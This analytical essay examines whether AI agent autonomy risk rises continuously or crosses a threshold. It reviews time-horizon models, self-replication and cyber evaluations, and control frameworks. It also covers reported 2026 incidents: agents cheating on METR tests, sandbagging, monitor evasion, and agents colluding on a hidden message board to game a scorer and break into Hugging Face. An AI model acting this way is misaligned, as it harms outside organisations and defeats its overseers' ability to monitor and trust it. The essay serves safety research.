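| 160 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 320 hours | 71% | 63% | 64% |

Every column changes smoothly because its formula is smooth, but the rates differ. As the horizon grows from 16 to 40 hours, the chance of success on a 160-hour task rises 64-fold with a constant hazard, about threefold on the Weibull curve and about twofold on METR's curve. METR found that the Weibull curve and its own curve predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well. Its suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so all three figures for 160 hours are extrapolations.

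### Agents that repair their own errors

Ord's model assumes that a single failed step ends the attempt, so its calculation wouldn't apply to an agent that noticed and corrected its mistakes. This might suggest that an agent that corrects its mistakes well enough has an unlimited horizon, which would be the kind of capability threshold that the continuum view denies.

Agents seem to be getting better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while earlier ones tended to repeat whatever had not worked. People may be better still. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their chance of failing in each minute were constant, they would succeed about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord pointed out that their actual success rate at that length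 was still above 20%, though he added that averaging testers of different ability could produce the same pattern.

Suppose an agent makes one serious error per hour of task and repairs a share *c* of them. The errors that it fails to repair end the attempt, and they arrive at a rate of 1 − *c* per hour, so the horizon is

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{1-c} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-c}$$

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors has a horizon of 6.9 hours. The horizon rises to 69 hours at 99% and 693 hours at 99.9%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the horizon, although someone watching the agent work would hardly notice the difference. Steady improvement in error repair could therefore look like a sudden increase in autonomy.

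The horizon grows steeply, but without a break at any finite length. It becomes infinite only when *c* is exactly 1, which would require the agent to catch every error, including those it has no means of detecting. If one error in 200 leaves no trace until it is too late, the horizon can't exceed 139 hours, however skilled the agent is at fixing the others.

Repair also takes time, and this does create a threshold. Suppose the agent can fix every error, but each repair takes *r* hours on average, and it keeps making one error an hour while it works on repairs. Each repair then leads to an average of *r* further errors, which need repairs of their own, so a project of *T* hours takes an average of *T*/(1 − *r*) hours in total. The threshold is at *r* = 1, as it was for the average size of a lineage of escaped agents, which follows the same series. When *r* is 0.9, the 160-hour project takes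 an average of 1,600 hours. When *r* is 1.1, the agent makes errors faster than it fixes them and will almost certainly never finish.

This may be the best case for a threshold in an agent's skill at ordinary work. As with the threshold at a reproduction number of 1, however, the change near it is gradual. The useful work that the agent does in a fixed period shrinks little by little as *r* approaches 1, and given 1,000 hours, it can expect to finish the project only if *r* is below 0.84. The value of *r* depends on the agent's operator as well as the model, because good logs and recent backups make repairs quicker, and the operator decides whether the agent has them.

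Assuming a constant hazard, even an agent with a 693-hour horizon would have only about a 0.02% chance of working for a year (8,760 hours) without a fatal error. Agents that had to sustain themselves indefinitely would therefore need to replace their losses, whatever their horizons.

### From success to harm

An agent that can complete a dangerous project does no harm unless somebody gives it the opportunity, it makes the attempt, and the defences fail. A simple model multiplies these factors together:

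$$\text{expected harm} = E \times q \times S \times F \times V$$

*E* is exposure, the number of runs in which an agent has the access it would need. *q* is propensity, the share of those runs in which it tries. *S* is the agent's chance of success, *F* is the chance that containment fails, and *V* is the severity of the result.

Suppose companies give agents the necessary access in 10 million runs a year, one run in 100,000 leads to an attempt at a 160-hour project, and containment fails 10% of the time. With a constant hazard and a 16-hour horizon, the expected number of incidents is 0.01 a year, or one a century. With a 40-hour horizon, it is 0.6 a year. To cancel the increase, defenders would have to reduce the containment failure rate, *F*, from 10% to 0.16%, or companies would have to reduce the number of runs with access to about 156,000 a year.

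On METR's curve, the same change raises the number of incidents from 1.2 to 2.3 a year, and halving access would roughly cancel the increase. If this flatter curve is right, it is much easier to defend the claim that access and oversight matter as much as capability. If the hazard is constant, a longer horizon could outweigh any security improvement a company is likely to make in the same period. But on the flatter curve, the risk is already over a hundred times higher at 16 hours.

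Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose agents succeed in 1% of attempts and containment fails in 1%. If the two are unrelated, both happen in one attempt in 10,000. But the skills that let an agent succeed may also help it get past its monitors. If containment failed in every successful attempt, the figure would be one in 100.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every pathway to harm, because different factors matter in different pathways. For example, people can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy, and propensity in the sense above is then irrelevant. A more careful model calculates the product separately for each pathway, such as fraud, sabotage or self-sustained spread, and adds the results.

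Adding the harm from many pathways tends to smooth the curve. Even if each of ten pathways opened suddenly, they would probably open at different horizons, and if they did similar amounts of damage, the total would rise in ten small steps. Differences between deployments would smooth the steps further, since an agent that could break into a small charity might fail to break into a bank.

But this argument works only if the harms are of similar size. Suppose nine pathways each add 1 unit of expected damage a year and the last to open adds 1,000. The total rises gradually to 9 and then jumps to 1,009. Someone who thinks self-sustaining agents would be far worse than everything else can therefore accept the factor model and still expect a jump. Differences between deployments don't smooth the rise much in that case either, because agents that spread need only one weak place to begin, whereas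 harm that stays where it starts depends on the average strength of the defences.

### Control as something people keep up

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats containment as an activity, whereas the factor *F* makes it look like something that either holds or fails. The paper adapts STAMP, a method that engineers use in safety-critical industries, which describes an organisation as a set of controllers. Each controller acts on a process, receives information about it and keeps a picture of the process's condition. Control is lost when the process leaves its safe limits. This can happen because the controller follows a bad rule, has an outdated picture, or receives information that is poor or late, even when every component works as designed.

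Delays in oversight matter more when agents are faster. Suppose a supervisor checks an agent's logs once every 24 hours and can stop a harmful project only while it is under way. The supervisor would catch half of the projects that take the agent 12 hours, but only about 4% of those that take it one hour. *F* therefore rises as agents get faster, even if the safeguards stay the same.

Barrett and colleagues also discuss how a control system can degrade gradually until control is lost. As an example, they analyse an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework takes the AI system as given and doesn't address how capable a model can safely be. It also covers only a simple arrangement of controller and process. It leaves out self-modifying systems and groups of agents, the cases that most concern people who expect a threshold.

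### Losing control without a rogue agent

People could also lose control even if every agent followed its instructions. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Their sources on slow loss of control include Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people lose influence little by little as societies depend more on AI.

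The argument is persuasive because each step in handing work to agents can be sensible. A company that lets agents set its prices may do better than one that waits for a manager's approval, and its rivals then have to follow. Governments and employers listen to people partly because they need workers and taxpayers. If agents did most of the work, people would have less bargaining power, even if they were richer.

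One objection is that people can hand over work without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and no realistic way back remains. A sceptic might add that people with obedient agents could ask those agents to warn them. But a warning wouldn't help much if any company that acted on it lost its customers to a competitor that ignored it.

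So the dispute is mostly about whether people can still reverse a handover to AI, and they can lose that ability without any advance in AI. Suppose a power company hands the running of its grid to agents. Forty of its engineers know how to run the grid by hand, and each year 10% of those who remain leave and are not replaced. If manual operation takes at least 15 people, the company can still safely switch the agents off after nine years, when 15 or 16 of these engineers are left. After ten years only about 14 are left, which is too few. The company could regain the ability by training new engineers, but until then it could not safely stop the system. The model might be the same throughout, with the same time horizon, and tests of its capabilities would show no change.

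## Controlled tests: whether measured autonomy jumps or climbs

Capability tests are the best evidence of how quickly agents' own skills are growing, though they can't show whether a power company still has engineers who could run its grid. The results often look like jumps, with one generation of models failing a task every time and the next completing it. The models may have changed abruptly, or the scoring may have hidden a gradual improvement. Researchers debated this question about language models before many of them were worried about agents.

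### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of the paper's examples, arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and then did much better. If the ability to add can appear this suddenly, the ability to escape might too.

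Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets a five-digit answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets the answer right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise became gradual. They also set the smaller models many more questions and found low but better-than-chance accuracy where a shorter test had recorded zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

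Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual gains. Wei later defended such scoring in a blog post, arguing that a near miss like 37 is useless to someone who asks for 15 + 23. Du and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tests, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose, even with scoring that gave partial credit. So scoring explains many of the sudden rises, but probably not all.

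Wei's defence matters most for autonomy, because an agent gains little from completing only part of an escape. All-or-nothing scoring may well be the right way to measure the danger, but it gives poor warning because the score stays near zero while the underlying skills improve.

### A task with 32 steps

The effect is stronger on longer tasks. Suppose an agent must get 32 steps right in a row, with the same chance of success at each. This is the half-life model from the previous section, with steps instead of minutes.

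| Success at each step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

From the first row to the last, the average number of steps roughly triples, while the chance of finishing rises about 21-fold. Small samples exaggerate the contrast. In ten runs, the 90% agent has a 71% chance of never finishing, so an evaluator would probably report that it can't do the task. The 98% agent would almost certainly finish at least once in ten runs.

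The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

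The rise from no complete runs to three could come from fewer errors at each step, without any new ability. If the steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would mean 95.3% success at each step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would mean 97.6%. The error rate would have halved, which is fast progress. The same calculation predicts about two complete runs in ten for Opus 4.6 and between four and five for Mythos Preview. Both models completed fewer, but chance could explain the shortfalls.

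Real runs are less tidy, because an agent can retry a failed step and some steps are harder than others. The averages hint at this. Three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. If all steps were equally hard, those seven should have averaged 13 or 14. Perhaps many of them got stuck at the same difficult point fairly late in the attack, though ten runs are too few to tell. A model that learned to get past such a point might suddenly start finishing, which is the sort of jump we would expect if there were a threshold.

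A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The earlier version finished three, but this is weak evidence that ability doubled. If the nine successes were assigned at random among the 20 runs, the two versions would differ by at least three successes 37% of the time. The later version also completed AISI's second simulation, an industrial-equipment scenario that the earlier version had failed. The Decoder described the newest models as so far above the previous trend that forecasting had become unreliable. That may be right, but the evidence for it has to come from AISI's wider set of tests, not from three extra successes.

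Those wider tests do show very quick improvement. On expert-level security puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. In the network simulation, results were still improving when runs reached their limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected further gains with a higher limit. This fits the continuum view, because an operator can raise an agent's chance of finishing by paying for more tokens, without changing the model.

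Nobody defended the simulated network, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Tests of self-replication

An agent would need more than the ability to break into a network to survive on its own, and AISI also built tests for the other abilities. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The team wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when they counted only the hardest version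 of each.

The 50% mark means the agent had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 7% chance of success in each would be enough. An ability can therefore register while it is still quite unreliable, which biases the score in the opposite direction from all-or-nothing scoring. Ten attempts may be a fair allowance for an agent that can try again unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure alerts the bank.

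Claude 3.7 Sonnet and competing models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass financial companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues judged that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but thought the ability could soon emerge if models improved in their weak areas or had human help.

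AISI later tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These averages don't show whether any single skill jumped, because they would climb in small steps even if models mastered each evaluation suddenly. AISI's charts, however, make every improvement look like a step, because they plot the best result so far as a line that stays flat until a model beats the record.

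An average success rate is also a poor guide to the chance of completing every stage. AISI found that models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at starting copies and keeping them running. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at obtaining resources, 70% at copying the weights, 50% at starting a copy and 30% at keeping it running. The average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four is about 9%. Raising the last rate to 60% doubles that chance but adds only 7.5 points to the average. Raising the first to 100% adds 2.5 points to the average and only about one point to the overall chance.

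At the early 2023 success rate of 5% per stage, the chance of completing all four stages would have been about one in 160,000, compared with about one in eight at 60% per stage. The average score rises 12-fold between those two cases, while the chance of completing the chain rises about 20,000-fold. The published average can therefore rise smoothly while the chance of completing the whole chain, which is what people fear, rises very steeply. That increase is still continuous, and anyone who has the scores for each stage can track it.

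AISI thought the models it tested were unlikely to manage to replicate in the real world, since the tasks simplify what an agent would have to do. Its results cover models released up to October 2025, so they don't include Mythos Preview or any later model.

### The claim that models had already crossed a red line

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a much more alarming conclusion with weaker models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan and colleagues gave each of two models ten trials at making a live, separate copy of itself. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B in 90%, according to *Resource acquisition*, a web page on AI and democratic governance. In a follow-up study, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some with as few as 14 billion parameters.

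The Fudan team's setup explains much of the difference between its result and AISI's. The team placed each model inside software that let it run commands and plan over several steps. They gave it access to its own files and hardware capable of running a second copy, and instructed it to replicate. The agent still had to work out how its own software fitted together, copy it, start it and deal with errors. But these tasks cover roughly one of RepliBench's four domains, and an easy version of it. The trials didn't test whether the agent could pay for a machine, pass an identity check, take guarded weights, or keep its copy running once a person tried to shut it down.

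The copies also gave the models little that was new. Meta and Alibaba had already published the models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could start a copy, and many people had done so.

By early 2025, models small enough to run on a good home computer could copy their own files, yet copies of them have not spread around the world. This is some evidence against the idea that risk changes in kind once a model can copy itself, but not against a threshold elsewhere. The Fudan team recorded a crossing because it defined its red line as successful copying. If its definition had required agents to sustain themselves, the team would have recorded no crossing in the same trials.

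Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two thresholds instead of one. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning, and crossing the red line means developers should suspend development or deployment. Below the yellow line is a green zone, where ordinary monitoring is enough. On self-replication, most of the models tested were in the green zone and a few reasoning models were in the yellow zone. No model crossed a red line on any of the risks examined. The laboratory's 2026 update added a replication test in which the agent has limited resources, which partly corrects for the generous conditions in the Fudan set-up.

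Two models on either side of the yellow line could be almost identical, but the zones are still useful because a developer who sees a model enter the yellow zone has time to prepare before the next one reaches the red zone. The developer has less time if the rise between the two lines is steep, and a chain of several stages can make it very steep.

### What METR's horizons show

METR's time horizons are the longest series of measurements of AI agents' skill, and offer the best chance of seeing a break in the trend, if there is one. The first four figures below come from METR's January 2026 table, from before it corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%.

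| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months. The implied doubling time between neighbouring models in the table ranges from about two to six months, so progress is uneven, but no single gap stands out as a threshold. Some unevenness is inevitable even if the underlying research advances steadily, because new models arrive only a few times a year.

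Some of the unevenness comes from the test. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the enlarged set, an increase of more than half, though the model had not changed. METR re-estimated 14 models on the enlarged set, and the new values generally lay within the old margins of error. The trend as a whole therefore seems sound, but the estimates are a less reliable guide to whether a particular model has crossed a particular line.

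The largest apparent leap near the end of the series is from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the horizon more than doubled in two and a half months, to about 12 hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought that prediction was much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is about the same as Opus 4.5's horizon, and the top is more than 12 times higher. The measurement is therefore compatible with anything from almost no progress between the two models to the biggest jump in the series.

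For Mythos Preview the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. That range includes the 40-hour mark from the opening example and almost any other threshold someone might propose for models of this strength. The interval is wide mainly because there are few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model completes three of five such tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Running each task again adds limited information, because agents often get the same result on a task every time.

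### When the agent cheats

In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of the tests by exploiting flaws in the set-up to pass without doing the work. More tasks would not have solved this problem, because the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. According to Metavert, METR calculated a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

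The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at a doubling every four months. This difference comes entirely from a decision about scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol is less capable than Opus 4.6 by the first figure, but by the last it can do projects that would take a person more than six working weeks.

None of the three ways to score cheating is obviously right. Counting cheated runs as failures assumes the agent couldn't have done the task properly, which nobody checked. Excluding them may leave only the tasks the agent found easiest. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it never did. Counting them as failures makes the most sense for an employer who wants the work done. For someone concerned about loss of control, the cheating may be more informative than any of the horizons, because an agent that looks for gaps in a scoring system might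 also look for gaps in a monitoring system. That would be evidence about the agent's propensities rather than its capabilities.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite in November, and they describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, citing a report by MIT Technology Review, wrote that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

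Training on tasks with quick, automatic checks has driven much of the progress in coding, but survival outside human control would also take slower judgements, such as whether a way of earning money will work. An average score across both kinds of task would hide the difference in progress between them. If models keep improving much faster at the first kind, they could seem very close to sustaining themselves for a long time without being able to, and any threshold would depend on the skill that improves more slowly.

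Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks may overstate the length of tasks agents can handle in real use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a commentator and critic of rapid forecasts, compared benchmark horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. He reports that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, even though he had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

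Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that would still leave agents three or four times worse in real work than on the benchmark. Without the adjustment, Naam's ratios would make a 40-hour threshold on a benchmark equivalent to about an hour of work inside a company. A policy that sets a time horizon therefore has to specify which tasks it is measured on and whose completion times it uses. Naam also found that the gap was widening, so this year's conversion might not hold next year.

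### What a laboratory can find out about self-sustaining agents

We should learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. An agent that can't keep a copy of itself running on an unguarded machine is very unlikely to manage it against a cloud company's security team, while one that can may still fail there for many other reasons. But a failure is only convincing if the evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can. AISI found that the software around a model made a big difference. In late 2024, the best such software from outside developers raised the average success rate on a set of coding problems by almost 40%. A model that fails a replication test may therefore pass it months later with better software, even if its weights haven't changed.

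The model might also fail on purpose. AISI confirmed that models can underperform on dangerous tasks when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of models doing this unprompted and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was in a test and acted differently. If models did hide an ability, the tests would show a flat line, then an apparent jump when they stopped hiding it.

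AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. A replication test of one model doesn't cover every route to survival, because an agent that runs on a company's commercial model has no weights to copy. In the earlier illustration, skipping the copying step would raise the agent's chance of completing the chain from about 9% to 13.5%.

The reproduction number, *R*, is the hardest thing to measure. Suppose evaluators released agents into a realistic copy of the internet, with working banks, cloud companies and security teams. Under the birth-death model, they would have to follow about 800 agents from start to shutdown to reliably distinguish an *R* of 0.9 or 1.1 from 1. They would have to repeat the test whenever the AI model or the defences changed. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its simulated networks, which would give a first idea of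 how fast defenders can shut agents down. But a simulation contains only the defenders its designers thought to include, and running the same experiment on the real internet would risk causing the outbreak it was meant to study.

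## Observed incidents: what agents in real use have done

Nobody has released agents onto the real internet to measure *R*, but AI companies already run large numbers of agents on their own computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, read that model's written reasoning, and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored agents.

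### Means, motive and opportunity

To start a rogue deployment, agents would need the means to do it, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards. These are close to the capability, propensity and opportunity described earlier.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

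Agents' opportunity to misbehave depended largely on monitoring, which caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thought they would find the monitors very hard to beat.

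METR graded rogue deployments by how much opposition they could survive. A minimal one only has to start. A more robust one would be large and stay hidden while the company actively investigated, or keep running while the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of these deployments to increase substantially within months.

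Robustness in this sense differs from self-sustaining operation. A rogue deployment inside a company uses the company's computers, so it never has to earn money or pass an identity check, but it does have to beat defenders who own the machines and can cut the power. In terms of the birth-death model, METR was mostly asking how high the shutdown rate *d* would be. Agents might become hard to remove from a company's own systems well before or well after they could support themselves elsewhere.

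The companies could not veto METR's report, but they could withdraw unannounced before approving the release of their information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left. They could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR relies on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

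The companies could also share only what they had noticed. SecurityWeek reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system in January 2026, before METR's assessment began. Anthropic didn't discover this until August.

METR tentatively planned a second industry-wide report for late 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early November. By then METR had published two narrower reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report itself, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had extensive non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought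 the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Neither review repeats the test across companies, so METR's forecast about robustness remains unchecked.

### The 2026 incidents compared

Agents have broken into real systems. The most serious cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which evaluators ask a model to attack a computer. To measure the model's full ability, evaluators often switch off the safeguards used in released products.

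OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers break-ins by three Claude models. The table also includes an incident at AISI, summarised in Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, and a false police tip, reported in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

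| Agents | Task | Access and safeguards | How far they went | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Exploit flaws in test software | No internet access intended; product safeguards off | Administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July; OpenAI began containment on 20 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | Cybersecurity test | Internet on deliberately; misuse filters off | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project | A human maintainer refused the code; AISI ended the runs |
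| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find hidden text in a fictional company's network | Internet on by mistake; product safeguards off | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data | Nobody noticed until Anthropic's review in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 at Anthropic's test partner | Same kind of test | Same | Malicious software ran on 15 real systems | The public software registry removed it after about an hour |
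| Anthropic's internal research model | Same kind of test | Same | Broke into a real company's application | The agent stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Try example tasks on random web pages | Live websites | Sent police a false tip about a homicide | Police flagged the tip as spam |

The table isn't complete. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, Meta reported a similar case in early August. Engadget also reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

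### How the Hugging Face attack grew

In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. By mistake, some agents had tasks that nobody could solve.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, between 1% and 6% of those launched, found an unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been seeking information about the scoring program so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. The counts are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on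 AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. They were running on computers that OpenAI was paying for.

Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the rest, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. This is evidence for the effect Crawley and Tanaka modelled, in which larger groups succeed more often. In their model, however, success adds new members to the group. The agents at OpenAI recruited others that were already running, and OpenAI had started all of them.

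If *R* counts new running copies, it was therefore probably close to zero. The number of agents grew because OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. Activity dropped after many runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Cadotte's result about a growing supply of escapees describes this situation better than an outbreak does, because people can sustain a population of agents that would never have sustained itself.

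### Warnings and response times

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were probing the network, but on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and they shut it down. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

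OpenAI notes that it trained these agents' model while the earlier message board existed. Training may have taught the model to look for other agents, in which case clearing the board could not have removed that behavior.

The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a commentator. OpenAI got its own decisive alert only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in. It linked the two events and began containment the next day.

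Other evaluators also acted quickly once they knew something was wrong. AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour it had ended the runs and isolated the machines. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began reviewing transcripts. Noticing the problems took far longer. OpenAI contained its agents nearly eight weeks after it first saw unauthorised internet access, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case.

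So the off switch worked, but it was hard to know when to use it. An eight-week delay allows roughly eight weeks' worth of harm if the agents don't multiply, but if their number doubled every week, it would grow 256-fold in that time. A defender of the threshold view can fairly say that companies survived these lapses partly because the agents could not yet reproduce.

### How much access explains

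All the known harm happened before any agent had reached self-sustaining operation, as we would expect on the continuum view. The most serious break-ins happened in tests with the usual product safeguards switched off. In Anthropic's three cases, the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The models broke in using basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their released products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. Neither company could test this on the original events, but it is plausible because those safeguards are meant to stop attacks of this kind.

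Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October supports the same reading with incidents at the low end of the scale. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

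Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, sent the false police tip during a task that had nothing to do with hacking. The tip did little damage because the police treated it as spam. If the web form had automatically triggered something, such as a payment or an emergency call-out, the same model's mistake would have been much more serious.

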